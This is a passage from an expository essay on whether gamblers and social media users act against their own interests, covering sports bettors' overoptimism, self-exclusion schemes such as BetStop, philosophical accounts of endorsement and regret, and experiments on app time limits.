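The evidence counted against three other explanations of the gap. If participants had misunderstood the question, they should have made the same error when recalling their past returns, but they remembered those as slightly worse than they were. If they had been boasting, a reward for accuracy should have lowered their forecasts, but it made no difference. Rounding to the nearest convenient number, if anything, understated their optimism.

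The sample probably understates bettors' forecast errors. The participants understood gambling better and showed fewer signs of problem gambling than weekly sports bettors in a national survey. When Brown and colleagues reweighted the sample to resemble those bettors, the average forecast error grew by about half.

### Paying to bet less

The experiment also tested for people like player C, who feel a pull they would rather not act on. Participants heard about a "Bet Less Bonus", which would pay them 2 cents for every dollar by which their betting over the next 30 days fell below a personal threshold. Their choices between the bonus and various fixed sums of money then showed how much they valued the bonus.

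Such a value can reveal a self-control problem. For example, a hypothetical bettor has a threshold of 1,000 dollars and expects to wager 700 dollars without the bonus and 500 with it.

- If he changed nothing, the bonus would pay him 6 dollars.
- Wagering 200 dollars less earns him another 4 dollars.
- He also gives up some bets that he would have liked to make. The first dollar he drops was worth almost nothing to him and the last was worth 2 cents, so the 200 dollars cost him about 2 dollars of value.

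The bonus is therefore worth 8 dollars to him if he is happy with how much he will bet. If he won't swap it for less than 9.40 dollars, the extra 1.40 must come from something else. Brown and colleagues interpret it as the amount he would pay to make his future self bet 200 dollars less, or 0.7 cents per dollar. Stanford IFDM's *Sports Bettingʼs Rise and the Line Between Entertainment and Problem Gambling* (2026), a policy brief on the experiment, compares the bonus to a swear jar.

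Participants in the experiment valued the bonus at 17.58 dollars, 12 per cent more than the average of 15.72 dollars it would have been worth to them if they had no wish to restrain themselves. They expected the bonus to reduce their betting by 274 dollars, so the extra 1.86 dollars is about 0.7 cents per dollar of reduced betting, less than a tenth of the error in their forecasts.

The figure of 0.7 cents includes only the self-control problems that people know they have. Somebody who doesn't foresee temptation should underestimate how much he will bet, so Brown and colleagues compared participants' forecasts of how much they would wager with what they actually wagered. Participants slightly overestimated, so Brown and colleagues treat 0.7 cents as the full size of the self-control problem.

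The small average is believable for this sample. One in five participants said they bet too much, but only 2 per cent said they bet because they couldn't stop. The study was too small to show much about severe gambling problems, and people who feel out of control may be less willing to let researchers watch their accounts. A bettor who thinks betting costs him nothing also has less reason to worry about betting too much, so the two biases may be less separate in people than in the calculation.

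To call the 0.7 cents a bias, one has to trust advance choices over choices in the moment, as with player C's morning limit. Brown and colleagues acknowledge this as a normative assumption. (Gamblers who bar themselves from casinos rely on the same premise, with more at stake.)

### Taxes, reminders and limits

Brown and colleagues combined the two biases in a model much like the one for the slot machine, except that the enjoyment of each extra dollar wagered falls as the total rises. A bettor keeps adding dollars until the next one seems worth nothing to him. At that point,

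enjoyment + true return + overestimate + pull = 0.

The last dollar he bets has a true return of −7.5 cents, which he overestimates by 7.5 cents. With a pull of 0.7 cents, his enjoyment of that dollar comes to −0.7 cents, which can be negative because betting takes time. Only the enjoyment and the true return count towards his good, so betting that dollar leaves him 8.2 cents worse off. His first bets of the week may still be well worth their cost.

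That distinction affects what a government should do. Brown and colleagues also asked participants how much they would have to be paid to stop betting for 30 days. On average, the benefit people saw in betting was larger than the cost of their overoptimism, which suggests that a complete ban would do more harm than good. A tax would instead reduce betting at the margin. The best single rate in the model is 4.97 cents per dollar wagered, more than twice the 2023 average of about 2 cents. The predicted fall in betting at that rate is 31 per cent in the paper's introduction and 29 per cent in its table of estimates.

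The best tax is lower than the average bias because people who bet large amounts tend to have more accurate beliefs, and their larger bets give them more weight in the calculation. A single rate also taxes bettors with accurate and mistaken beliefs equally, so in the model it achieves only half the benefit of an ideal system that taxes each bettor according to his own errors.

In the model, even a 20 per cent reduction in overoptimism would do more good than the tax, so correcting bettors' beliefs directly would be better if someone could do it. The researchers tried one method that sportsbooks favour, showing a random half of the participants their actual returns since January and letting them revise their forecasts. Each cent of good or bad news moved a forecast by about 0.09 cents in the expected direction. But the news wasn't bad on average, because participants had not overestimated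 their past returns, and the most overoptimistic people didn't get the worst news. According to Stanford IFDM, bettors already remembered their losses but thought the future would be different.

These bettors remembered their losses, so theories that attribute overconfidence to forgetting losses do not explain their error. They may have put their losses down to bad luck and their wins to skill, which would let them draw the wrong conclusion from an accurate record.

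The researchers also required half the participants to enter a weekly limit on each betting account, though anyone who didn't want one could type 9,999,999 dollars. The limits people chose would have reduced their betting by about 3 per cent on average, less than half of the 7.7 per cent that the model attributes to self-control problems. People who showed no sign of such problems almost never chose a limit that would restrict them. Many who did show signs also avoided one, apparently because they didn't know how much they would want to bet in the coming weeks.

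Comparisons between these randomly chosen groups deserve some caution because dropout was correlated with the treatment participants received, according to the public registry entry for *An Experimental Investigation of Mobile Sports Betting Consumption* (Brown, Grasley and Guido, 2024). This is less of a worry for the main finding, which compares participants' forecasts with their own results.

### How a bet can reveal a mistake

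The forecasts came from a survey, but economists often prefer to learn from choices. Köszegi and Rabin (2008) argue in *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* that choices can reveal errors as well as values if one adds a modest assumption.

Their simplest example is a bet on a fair coin. A woman can bet on tails, which gives her a 45 per cent chance of a dollar if tails comes up, or on heads, which gives her a 55 per cent chance of a dollar if heads comes up. After seeing six heads in a row, she bets on tails. Let *q* be the probability she gives to tails. If she wants the dollar and doesn't care which side the coin lands on, she must think that

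0.45 × *q* > 0.55 × (1 − *q*),

so *q* must be above 0.55. The true figure is 0.5, so she is mistaken. She probably believes that tails is "due", an error known as the gambler's fallacy.

One could avoid this conclusion by saying that she likes to bet on tails after a run of heads. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem guarantees that some such reward function will fit her behavior. Köszegi and Rabin call preferences like these "wacky", and add that accepting that she is mistaken makes her other choices more informative. Suppose that after six heads she asks for blueberries if the next flip is tails and huckleberries if it is heads, and that after six tails she asks for the reverse. If she thinks the run is about to end, she is asking for blueberries in the case she considers more likely, so we can infer that she prefers them, but if she merely has odd tastes about coins, we can't infer which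 fruit she prefers.

In the general method, the investigator first makes a minimal assumption about preferences so that bets reveal beliefs, then compares those beliefs with the true probabilities. If they differ, the investigator looks for a theory of the mistake that also explains behaviour elsewhere. Köszegi and Rabin suggest applying this method to small investors who lose money by trading too often. If these investors would also bet that the shares they buy will beat other shares, misjudgment of the shares explains their trading better than enjoyment does.

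An ordinary sports bet reveals less about the bettor's beliefs than the bet on the coin. A supporter who backs her own team may expect it to win, or may simply want the match to matter more. The method also requires that a dollar be worth the same to her whatever the result, which may not hold when she cares who wins. Brown and colleagues' forecasts avoid part of this problem. When the researchers rewarded accuracy, a participant who wanted the reward had a reason to report what he believed about his returns, much as the woman had a reason to bet on the side she thought more likely.

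Even the minimal assumption is an assumption, but Köszegi and Rabin reply that every account of preferences needs one, including accounts on which people never make mistakes. In their most extreme example, a person always picks cake over a painful death. Even if she is perfectly rational, her choices can't rule out that she would be happiest if someone imposed the painful death on her without offering a choice. Everyone dismisses this possibility, but for reasons other than her behaviour. In a note, Köszegi and Rabin concede that their assumptions may involve value judgements, and add that the standard approach has the same problem.

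Their method is also less decisive when people predict their own choices. Suppose a pregnant woman predicts that she will give birth without an anaesthetic, and then asks for one. Her prediction was wrong, but there are two possible reasons. She may have underestimated the pain, in which case her later choice is the better one, or she may have given in to it against her own wishes. A sports bettor's forecast of his returns doesn't raise this difficulty, because it can be compared with what he earned.

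### How much the belief test assumes

The average participant's forecast was wrong, and showing this requires no assumptions about how people should live. This error means that participants bet too much only if three further things are true.

Participants' expectation of breaking even can explain why they bet only if they act on it, rather than just stating it when asked. The rewards for accuracy make deliberate exaggeration unlikely, but they don't ensure that participants have an opinion to report. Far more people answered exactly zero than any other figure, and some of them may have meant only that they had no idea. The parlay bettors' forecasts barely reflected their much worse results, but they would look similar whether the bettors believed them or had no opinion.

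The argument also assumes that bettors would bet less if they knew their true expected returns. Someone who bets for fun might not. Four in five participants said that betting made sport more fun to watch, while only 39 per cent gave winning money on average as a reason for betting. Brown and colleagues asked participants what they would do if they learned that they were 2 per cent worse at making money than they had thought. Participants predicted a cut about half as large as the 34 per cent reduction produced by the Bet Less Bonus, which was also worth 2 cents per dollar. This supports the assumption, but the question was hypothetical. The reminder of past returns could have tested the assumption directly, but it didn't correct participants' overoptimism, so nobody knows how they would bet if they were not overoptimistic.

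Both assumptions go beyond the betting records, so they are normative in the first sense described earlier, but they are factual claims that a better experiment could test. An assumption about hope is harder to treat as a testable fact. Like the version of player A whose daydreams depended on an overestimate, a bettor may enjoy Saturday's matches more because he thinks he is going to win. Brown and colleagues accept that this enjoyment is real and count it as a true preference. They treat his optimism as a bias only to the extent that it makes him misjudge what betting costs.

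The distinction matters a great deal for anyone who wants to tell the bettor the truth, but little for a tax, which leaves his hopes alone. Suppose a man bets 150 dollars a week believing that he breaks even, and would bet 70 if he knew that he lost 7.5 cents per dollar. After counting the pleasure he gets from betting, the 80 dollars he would drop range from some that are barely worse than not betting to some that cost him the full 7.5 cents. If the cost rises steadily between the two, it averages 3.75 cents per dollar, so dropping these bets leaves him 3 dollars a week better off. But if believing that he breaks even is worth 4 dollars a week to him, learning the truth leaves him a dollar a week worse off overall.

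Brown and colleagues assume that correcting beliefs would not reduce enjoyment in this way. They report a test that rules out a large effect of beliefs on how much people enjoy each extra dollar wagered. The test could miss the man's 4 dollars, because they come from thinking of himself as a winner and don't depend on how much he bets.

Whether a bettor's hope should count towards his good is partly a question of value. Many people would say that his pleasure is worth less than it feels because it depends on a false belief about his money, or that he is entitled to the truth even if it makes his weekends duller. Others would leave him alone. But even if his hope counts in full, he is still wrong about what his bets cost, and he would presumably want to know that if he could keep the pleasure. The case for calling this a bias is therefore much stronger than it was for near-misses, where it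 depended entirely on how much the pull to keep playing should count towards a person's good.

Stanford IFDM defines "problem gambling" as any betting that a rational consumer would not do. Under this definition, the man with the 150 dollars is a problem gambler, although he may have no addiction, no debts and no wish to stop. The experiment supports the claim that he misjudges the cost, but "problem gambler" usually implies more than that.

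### Lottery players

A lottery ticket is also a variable reward that loses money on average, but Lockwood, Allcott and colleagues (2025) found in *What Drives Demand for State-Run Lotteries?* that players do not, on average, overestimate what a ticket returns. Brown and colleagues contrast this finding with their own. A likely reason for the difference is that lotteries involve no skill. A sports fan who hears experts argue about the next match all week can come to believe that he knows better than the sportsbook, while a lottery player has little reason to prefer one set of numbers to another.

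By this test, the average sports bettor is mistaken and the average lottery player is not. Unpredictable rewards can't explain the difference, since sports bets and lotteries both have them.

Lottery players may still make other mistakes. Lockwood and colleagues estimate that Americans would spend 43 per cent less on lotteries if they were unbiased, and attribute the rest to things such as entertainment and the pleasure of anticipation. According to Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's online magazine, "unbiased" means having perfect self-control, correct beliefs about returns, and the financial and statistical skills of the survey's top scorers. Since players' beliefs about returns are roughly right on average, most of the 43 per cent presumably comes from poor self-control and weaker financial and statistical skills.

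That estimate requires a stronger assumption than comparing forecasts with results does. People who are bad at statistics spend more on lotteries, and the calculation counts the extra spending as error. The extra spending could partly reflect a difference in taste, because someone who thinks easily about probabilities may also find it harder to daydream about a jackpot.

Lottery sales raise a similar problem. Lockwood and colleagues found that ticket sales respond to changes in the average value of the jackpot but not to changes in the second prize. Someone who cared only about a ticket's average return would respond to both. The pattern suggests that players give extra weight to the tiny chance of an enormous prize. A player who does this may know the exact odds, in which case comparing his beliefs with the true odds cannot show whether he is making a mistake.

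## Gamblers who bar themselves from casinos

In self-exclusion, a gambler asks a casino or betting firm to refuse her entry or service for a fixed time. Once she has signed, the firm must turn her away even if she changes her mind. Player C did something similar on a small scale when she decided in the morning to limit her evening's spins to zero. An observer who treats her limit as evidence of a bias has to trust her *reflective endorsement*, meaning what she approves of after calm, informed consideration, over what she does at the machine. Tens of thousands of real gamblers have put themselves in her position by joining national self-exclusion schemes.

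### What happens after people sign up

Australia's BetStop is among the best documented of these schemes, although it covers online and telephone betting rather than casinos. It opened in August 2023. A gambler can register once to bar herself from about 180 licensed firms, for anywhere from three months to life. The firms must also close her accounts and stop sending her advertisements. According to *BetStop*, a statistics page from the Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA), 65,430 people had registered by 30 June 2026. The ban was still running for 40,160 of them, and the others had completed their term or cancelled it.

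ACMA's *National Self-exclusion Register research* (2025) describes a survey of 381 people, of whom 340 were still on the register. Among those who used to bet on sport or racing online or by phone, 81 per cent had stopped and another 15 per cent had cut down. Over three quarters of respondents said their quality of life had improved. The closest measure of regret about signing up is the 14 per cent who had tried to cancel early. Only 2 per cent had succeeded. Another 47 people had extended their ban, and 41 had registered again.

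These figures probably make the scheme look better than it is. Only 3 per cent of the people invited took part, and all of them had earlier agreed to let researchers contact them. More than half of the respondents had chosen a lifetime ban, compared with 39 per cent of everyone on the register, so people who came to resent their ban may well be missing from the sample.

Firms do not always meet their obligations under self-exclusion schemes. ACMA (2026) investigated the betting company Entain after seven complaints and examined a sample of 50 customers who had registered. The investigation found more than 500 breaches of the rules, according to BettingJobs' *Non stop*, a trade news item, and one customer went on gambling for over a year. Gamblers also find ways around their own bans. A quarter of BetStop users who already bet in person did so more often after registering. In Sweden, whose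 national scheme covers all licensed gambling, *Gambling Despite Nationwide Self-Exclusion* reports that 38 per cent of self-excluded gamblers gambled anyway. It also cites a review of casino schemes in which between 8 and 55 per cent of people got back into a casino that was supposed to refuse them. A gambler's breach is hard to interpret, because she may have changed her mind about the ban, or she may want it as much as ever and have failed to keep to it.

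Few studies compare excluded gamblers with anyone else. Lischer, Schwarz and colleagues (2023), in *Gambling Behavior of Excluded Gamblers in a Multi-venue Exclusion System*, did so in Switzerland, where a ban from one casino applies to all of them and to licensed gambling websites. They surveyed 242 casino gamblers three times over a year. Among the 33 who were banned throughout, the average score on a 20-point questionnaire about gambling problems fell from 5.0 to 2.8, while among the 133 who were never banned it stayed at about 1.3. But people tend to ask for a ban when their gambling problems are at their worst, and some would have improved anyway. The comparison group had few problems to recover from, so its scores can't be used to estimate how many would have.

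Only 12 per cent of the excluded gamblers in the Swiss study stopped gambling altogether, and 62.6 per cent had at least one ban lifted. Casinos initiated some of these bans. In 2025, gamblers requested 8,021 of the 16,429 new Swiss bans, according to the national regulator's page *Gambling ban* (FGB, 2026). A gambler who applies to have her own ban lifted may regret requesting it, or may think it has served its purpose.

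### Wanting to want

Suppose that Ruth and Vera, like player C, get 2 cents of enjoyment from each spin and feel a pull worth 11 cents. They each play the same machine for 600 spins, lose 48 dollars on average and leave at the same hour. Ruth hates the pull and wishes it would go away, while Vera is glad of it and would be sorry to lose it.

Harry Frankfurt described this difference in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as gamble. A second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, a first-order desire. Frankfurt was most interested in what he called second-order volitions, where a person wants a particular desire to be the one that moves her to act. He illustrated the difference between second-order desires and volitions with a doctor who treats addicts and would like to feel their craving in order to understand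 it, but does not want to act on it by taking the drug.

Frankfurt's unwilling addict wants the drug, also wants to abstain, and wants the second desire to prevail. When it doesn't, he can say that a force other than his own has moved him. The willing addict is equally addicted but approves of his craving, and would try to renew it if it faded. Ruth is like the unwilling addict and Vera like the willing one. (Frankfurt also imagined an addict who has no view about which of his desires should win, and called him a "wanton".)

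Under reflective endorsement, player C's pull counts towards her good if she approves of it. This rule sets *k*, the share of the pull that counts, which brain scans and pleasure ratings could not determine. Ruth does not approve of her pull, so *k* is 0 and she ends the evening 36 dollars worse off. Vera pressed the same button at the same moments, but she approves of her pull, so *k* is 1 and she ends the evening 30 dollars better off.

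The rule is crude, since Vera could welcome the pull without every cent of it being a benefit to her. Frankfurt also wanted to explain free will and what distinguishes persons from other creatures, not to measure anyone's welfare, so getting from "she disowns this desire" to "acting on it is a mistake" requires a further premise.

Gary Watson asked in *Free Agency* (1975) why a desire should gain authority by being about another desire. Ruth may want not to want to gamble only because her parents taught her that gambling was wicked, and she may dislike having been brought up that way. Frankfurt had argued in 1971 that someone who commits herself decisively to one of her desires has settled the matter and need not consider a third or fourth order. This fairly describes how people stop asking, but it gives no reason to think that they stop in the right place. Watson suggested that the authority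 comes from her judgement of what is worth doing, whatever order of desire that judgement concerns.

If a self-exclusion scheme opened, Ruth would sign up and Vera would not, so their records would differ for the first time. Armstrong and Mindermann's all-knowing observer would have foreseen this, but he would still have to assume that one signature reveals more about Ruth's values than 600 spins do. He could not assume the same of every signature. In the Australian survey, 13 per cent of registrants had not bet online or by phone in the year before they joined, and many of these only wanted to stop the advertising. One registrant signed up so that no gambling would appear on his bank statements while he applied for a mortgage.

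### A sword, an iPhone and regret

Armstrong proposed getting such premises from regret (in the everyday sense, not the quantity defined earlier), by assuming that when people express regret, they are giving true information about their reward functions. He worked out what this assumption achieves in a very small example, in which someone has an even chance of receiving a sword or an iPhone. She says she is happy if she gets the sword and unhappy if she gets the phone.

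Her reward function has four parts, any of which may be negative:

- *α*, the extra value to her of getting the sword and not the phone
- *β*, the extra value of saying "happy" and not "unhappy", whichever gift she has
- *γ*, a further value of saying "happy" when she has the sword
- *δ*, a further value of saying "happy" when she has the phone

Armstrong allows only two planners. One is perfectly rational, and the other always does the opposite of what the reward function recommends. If she is rational, saying "happy" must be worth at least as much as saying "unhappy" after the sword, and no more than it after the phone:

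*β* + *γ* ≥ 0 and *β* + *δ* ≤ 0.

If she is anti-rational, both signs turn round:

*β* + *γ* ≤ 0 and *β* + *δ* ≥ 0.

Neither line contains *α*. She did not choose which gift arrived, and without a further assumption her words are only sounds that she likes or dislikes making, so the observer can't rule out that she was longing for the phone.

If her regret is accurate, *α* must be at least zero, which rules out every reward function on which she prefers the phone. But the anti-rational planner is still possible, because the assumption guarantees only that her reports are correct, not that she meant them to be. On that account, she prefers the sword and wants to conceal this by saying that she is unhappy with it, but she is so bad at lying that she tells the truth instead.

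In the gambler's case, the sword corresponds to an evening at home and the phone to an evening at the machine. If her regret on Saturday is accurate, the evening at home was worth more to her, whether she reports the regret honestly or reveals it while trying to hide it. An observer who only wants to know which evening is better for her doesn't need to settle whether she is honest.

To separate the two planners, Armstrong lets the person influence which gift she gets. If she tries to get the sword and then says she is glad to have it, she is probably rational. If she tries to avoid it and then says she wanted it, she is probably anti-rational. She might also be good at obtaining gifts and bad at talking about them, but that planner takes longer to describe, so a preference for simple explanations counts against it after several variations of the experiment. Simplicity alone could not identify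 the sensible account, but it becomes useful once the observer assumes that regret is accurate. But a gambler who regrets gambling each week and returns the next does need one of the complicated planners, one that works badly when she is at the machine and well when she talks about it.

Armstrong does not think that regret is always accurate. Its accuracy depends on whether the person is speaking privately, whether the gift came from a beloved but formal relative who is standing in front of her, and whether she is really talking about the gift. Once the assumption includes "depending on the context", someone must describe the contexts, and if the description is long, the assumption loses much of the support that its simplicity gave it. Asking people which expressions of regret are genuine would mean relying on their own reports again, as Armstrong points out in *Normative assumptions*, and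 they may be no more reliable about their sincerity than about their presents.

The same essay separates regret about an outcome from regret about an action. A bettor who says "if only they had scored" shows that he wanted to win, while one who says "I knew it was stupid when I did it" is describing himself as partly irrational. The two are easy to confuse after a heavy loss, because "I should never have played" may mean little more than "I wish I had won". An observer could check by asking him after a winning night whether he regrets having played.

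Armstrong treats such an assumption as part of the definition of what a person values, so it is neither correct nor incorrect in itself. People can only judge for themselves whether the definition is a good one.

### Which self signs the form

There are good reasons to side with the calm self. On Saturday morning Ruth can look at her bank statement, and she is thinking about the rent and her daughter's school trip, whereas on Friday night she has only the last few spins in front of her. She also gives the same answer on Monday and Wednesday, while the urge to play fades once she is out of sight of a machine.

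None of these reasons is conclusive. Ruth knows on Saturday what the game costs, but she may have forgotten how it feels. The economist George Loewenstein has argued that people tend to underestimate an urge when they are not feeling it. If the excitement has some value, Ruth may undervalue it when she is calm. A judgement can also be stable because it is a prejudice. Someone who always takes the long view may save for a retirement that she will be too ill to enjoy.

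People are often far from calm when they sign up, and a decision made in despair reflects a momentary state as much as one made in excitement does. Many of the Australians whom ACMA's researchers interviewed had joined during a brief and infrequent "window of opportunity", in some cases straight after losing a lot of money. One had known about the register for six months before making what he called a "there and then" decision, furious with himself. Swedish gamblers in *Exploring the Users’ Perspective of the Nationwide Self-Exclusion Service for Gambling Disorder* mentioned family conflicts, money troubles, and winning a large sum and quickly gambling it away. A German gambler quoted in *‘We are not the ones to blame’* said that he was always "very radical" in the phases when he wanted to stop, and might have banned himself for life.

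Shame and other people's opinions also play a part. Some of the Australians registered under pressure from a spouse or parent. *Gambling Harm-Minimisation Tools and Their Impact on Gambling Behaviour* describes a study of a scheme covering several venues. About a third of participants broke their ban, and the main reason for keeping to it was fear of the embarrassment of being noticed. Staying away for that reason does not show that a gambler rejects her wish to play.

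People's views some months after signing up are better evidence than their signatures. One Australian registrant would have left the scheme by now if leaving were easy, but was glad it was hard. This is a second-order volition much as Frankfurt described it, because the person wants to bet but wants not to act on that desire. The few interviewees who had tried to cancel were all glad to still be on the register. People who sign up again after a ban expires are perhaps the most informative, because they know what exclusion is like and are free to bet when they choose it, though even they may be reacting to a recent loss. Signing up also costs nothing, unlike a choice about the Bet Less Bonus, so it cannot show how strongly anyone wants to be kept out.

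The rules of these schemes favour the self that signs. Joining BetStop is quick, but leaving early requires talking to a doctor or counsellor. In Massachusetts, a casino gambler can renew or extend her ban but cannot shorten it, and according to the Massachusetts Gaming Commission's *Voluntary Self-Exclusion (VSE) FAQs* (2026), she must attend a session before she can return. A designer who was neutral between the two selves would presumably ask people to think it over both before joining and before leaving. The unequal treatment can be defended without deciding which self is wiser, because a gambler who returns too early can lose her house, while a needless ban deprives her of some enjoyable evenings.

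### The inner rational agent

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, reject the search for a privileged self. Many behavioural economists treat inconsistent choices as errors and try to work out what the person would have chosen with complete information, full attention, unlimited cognitive ability and perfect self-control. Infante and colleagues call this "preference purification" and argue that it treats a human being as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, which distorts what the agent wants to do. Economists who use the method don't explain how this agent reasons or why its preferences would be consistent.

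One of the experiments they discuss resembles Ruth's problem. In 1998 Read and van Leeuwen let workers choose a free snack to be delivered a week later. People who chose in the late afternoon, when most are hungrier, picked more unhealthy snacks than people who chose just after lunch, even when the delivery time was the same. The time of day when someone chooses seems a poor reason for wanting a different snack next week. But this doesn't show whether the apple or the Mars bar was the mistake, just as the conflict between Ruth's mornings and evenings doesn't show which of them is the lapse.

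Armstrong's essay also supports this point, describing rationality as largely a theory about what shouldn't matter. If someone offers more for a product after hearing a random number, people call it a bias. They are less sure if she offers more because the seller complimented her, and if the exchange will be broadcast, her response seems perfectly reasonable. People also tend to dismiss a small, isolated preference as a quirk or a compulsion when it doesn't fit the story a person tells about herself. The lights of the casino fit Vera's story but not Ruth's.

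Infante and colleagues then imagine SuperReasoner, who has Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control but is otherwise just like an ordinary man called Joe. In a cafeteria, Joe is more likely to take the cream cake if it is prominently displayed. The display might still influence SuperReasoner, because he can remember what is in the cake and carry out whatever he decides, but neither ability settles how much he should want it. If Ruth had the same powers, she would know her expected loss exactly and could leave whenever she resolved to, but what she resolved might still depend on whether she decided at breakfast or beside the machine.

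They do accept that some choices are plainly mistakes. If energy companies sell identical electricity at different prices, a customer who picks the more expensive tariff makes a mistake, because price ranks the tariffs independently of her point of view. The sports bettors who expected to break even made a similar mistake about their returns. Infante and colleagues contrast such errors with a two-year-old's wish for chocolate. A parent who limits the chocolate may be doing the child good, but the child wants a real pleasure and is not making a mistake. By the same reasoning, a ban could benefit a gambler whose wish to play was not a mistake.

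Daniel Hausman, whose 2012 defence of purification they criticise, understands a preference as a judgement that takes into account everything a person thinks relevant. This answers the charge of inventing a second person inside the first, because it requires only that people judge worse in some conditions than in others. Hausman also denies that well-being consists in getting what one prefers. He holds that preferences are usually good evidence of what benefits someone, and weaker evidence when addiction or short-sightedness has distorted them. But this assumes that we have some idea of what is good for Ruth apart from her preferences, since otherwise we could not tell which conditions distort them.

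Self-exclusion also differs from the cafeteria case because Ruth actually signed the form, so nobody has to imagine what a purified Ruth would choose. Bernheim and Rangel's later method also works from actual choices. If it excludes her choices at the machine as impaired, it implies that she is better off at home. If it includes them, her choices conflict and the method can't determine which option is better for her. The disagreement is then about whether a pull like hers counts as an impairment, which is a narrower question than whether she contains a rational agent.

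Peter Railton, in *Moral Realism* (1986), offered a more ambitious account. A person's good is what she would want her actual self to want if she had full and vivid information about her situation and made no errors of reasoning. With such vivid information, this idealised Ruth remembers both how a winning streak feels, which the calm Ruth forgets, and the harm it does. SuperReasoner is still a difficulty, since her advice might change with the hour or her mood. A defender of informed preferences can accept this for cream cake, where perhaps neither choice is better for the person. But the advice about a habit that takes the rent money would probably be the same at any hour. This seems the best of the replies, because it requires consistency only where a lot is at stake. It also suggests a practical test, which is to ask Ruth at different times, after wins and after losses, with and without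 her family in the room.

### Endorsing ruin

A hypothetical gambler has lost his savings and his flat at the casino. He understands the odds and has added up his losses. When calm, he says that nothing else has ever made him feel so alive and that he would do it all again. It was easy to say that Vera made no mistake when her evening cost 48 dollars, but the same rule implies that this man isn't making one either.

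A gambler who endorses his way of life may be deceiving himself. Many of the interviewed BetStop users described periods of denial, and an endorsement given before a disaster may not survive it. One man, whom the researchers call Drew, lost a large sum, became homeless and moved into a tent in the bush. He signed up as soon as casino staff told him about the register. But someone who insists that no informed person could ever endorse such a life is no longer asking what the gambler endorses. Another response, based on what philosophers call an objective-list theory of well-being, is that a home and good health benefit people whether or not they care about them. This view is respectable, but it makes the gambler's endorsement irrelevant.

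It may be better to accept that the gambler's life is going badly even though he is not biased, in the sense of doing worse than he could by his own reward function. His family can have strong reasons to stop him without claiming that he has misjudged what he wants, just as the parent had a reason to put the chocolate away.

Gamblers' endorsement of their gambling is less trustworthy when the gambling itself produced it. Suppose a woman has spent her evenings in a casino for 20 years, has lost touch with everyone outside it, and can no longer picture another way to spend a Friday. She sincerely approves of her habit, but her approval is weak evidence that the habit is good for her, because it removed her alternatives. Jon Elster wrote about preferences shaped by a lack of alternatives in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are not worth having.

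But every endorsement has causes. A man who has been on BetStop for a year and no longer misses betting has also adapted to the options available to him, and a support group may have taught him to describe his past as an illness. If the woman's approval is suspect because of its origin, his regret may be too. To tell such cases apart, John Christman suggested in *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991) asking whether a person would object to how she came by a desire if she paid attention to the process. The man would probably be content with how he lost interest in betting, while the woman might be dismayed to realise that she grew fond of the casino as her friends dropped away. If she isn't dismayed, her desire passes the test, although the history she is judging has also shaped her judgment.

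A year away from the casino would let the woman compare her life without it to her life now. Of the 26 or so former BetStop users who answered the question, 58 per cent had gone back to online or telephone betting on sport or racing after stopping completely during their ban. Most of those betting again said they now spent less than before. If the woman also went back, she would have experienced both ways of living, but an observer would still have to decide whether she had chosen to return or relapsed.

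## Social media users who accept limits

Few gamblers ever bar themselves from gambling, and many who do have just lost a lot of money. Limits on phone use are much milder, and many people without a serious problem want them. In *Digital Addiction* (2021; final version 2022), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song measured how much less time people would spend on social media if they could decide in advance. They restated the results for policymakers in *Digital addiction* (2026).

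### Payments and limits

In spring 2020 the researchers recruited about 2,000 American adults with Android phones, using advertisements that didn't reveal the study's subject. Participants installed an app called Phone Dashboard, which recorded their screen time. The study covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which participants initially used for an average of 153 minutes a day in total.

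A random quarter of participants could earn $2.50 for each hour by which they reduced their use of these apps during one three-week period. While the payments lasted, this group used the apps for 56 minutes a day less than the others, or 39 per cent less. They still used them for 19 minutes a day less in the three weeks after the payments ended, and 12 minutes a day less in the three weeks after that. Allcott and colleagues take this persistence as evidence of habit, meaning that using the apps today increases demand for them later.

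In a separate draw, the researchers let 60 per cent of participants set a daily time limit on each app. A new limit took effect the next day, and most people could extend it only after a delay, if at all. Nobody earned anything by setting one, but 89 per cent set limits tight enough to restrict them at some point, and 78 per cent still had such limits in the last three weeks. Use of the six kinds of app fell by an average of 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent, over 12 weeks. For comparison, the limits that sports bettors chose would have reduced their betting by about 3 per cent.

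About half of the 22 minutes went to other apps on the same phone. Participants also had help from the surveys in setting limits that matched their own ideal, and Allcott and colleagues expect that the tool alone would have had less effect. Still, after three weeks with the limits, participants were willing to give up an average of $4.20 to keep them for another three.

Participants without payments or limits underestimated their future use by about 6 minutes a day, or 4 per cent. They made this mistake repeatedly, although they were reminded of their recent use in the surveys and were paid for accurate predictions. People in the payment group predicted the payment's effects well. They expected to cut their use by 52 minutes a day and foresaw that part of the cut would last.

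But they hardly acted on this knowledge. According to Becker and Murphy's theory of rational addiction, they should have started cutting back before the payments began. Their response in advance was about 12 per cent of what the researchers' model predicts for people with full foresight. People seem to ignore their habits when choosing, even though they understand them when asked.

### From 24 minutes to 31 per cent

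Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cause 31 per cent of participants' use of these apps. The figure comes from a model, not from a fall of that size in the experiment. The simplest version of the model works in three steps.

1. The payments show how strongly people respond to a price. A price of $2.50 an hour cut use by 56 minutes a day, so a cut of a full hour would take about $2.68 an hour.
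2. The limits show the strength of the pull. They cut use by 24.3 minutes a day in the first three weeks, and by the first step a price of about $1.09 an hour would have done the same. If the limits remove the pull completely and do nothing else, the pull is worth $1.09 an hour. It corresponds to the 11 cents per spin that player C feels at the slot machine.
3. The weeks after the payments show how habit multiplies the effect. An extra minute of daily use in one three-week period adds about 0.34 minutes in the next and 0.10 in the one after, and about 0.49 minutes over all later periods.

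Suppose that the pull disappeared for good, and let *x* be the eventual fall in daily use. The fall consists of the direct effect and the weakening of the habit, so

*x* = 24.3 + 0.49*x*,

which gives about 48 minutes. That is 31 per cent of 153.

The third step doubles the estimate, and it is the least secure. If habits work as the model assumes, the effect of the limits should have grown as people got out of the habit. With the estimated numbers, the model predicts a fall in use of about 41 minutes a day by the last three weeks of the test. The actual fall had shrunk slightly, to 19 minutes a day in the final week. Allcott and colleagues point out this conflict and suggest that people may have become less motivated to use the limits, or that habits respond differently to limits than to prices.

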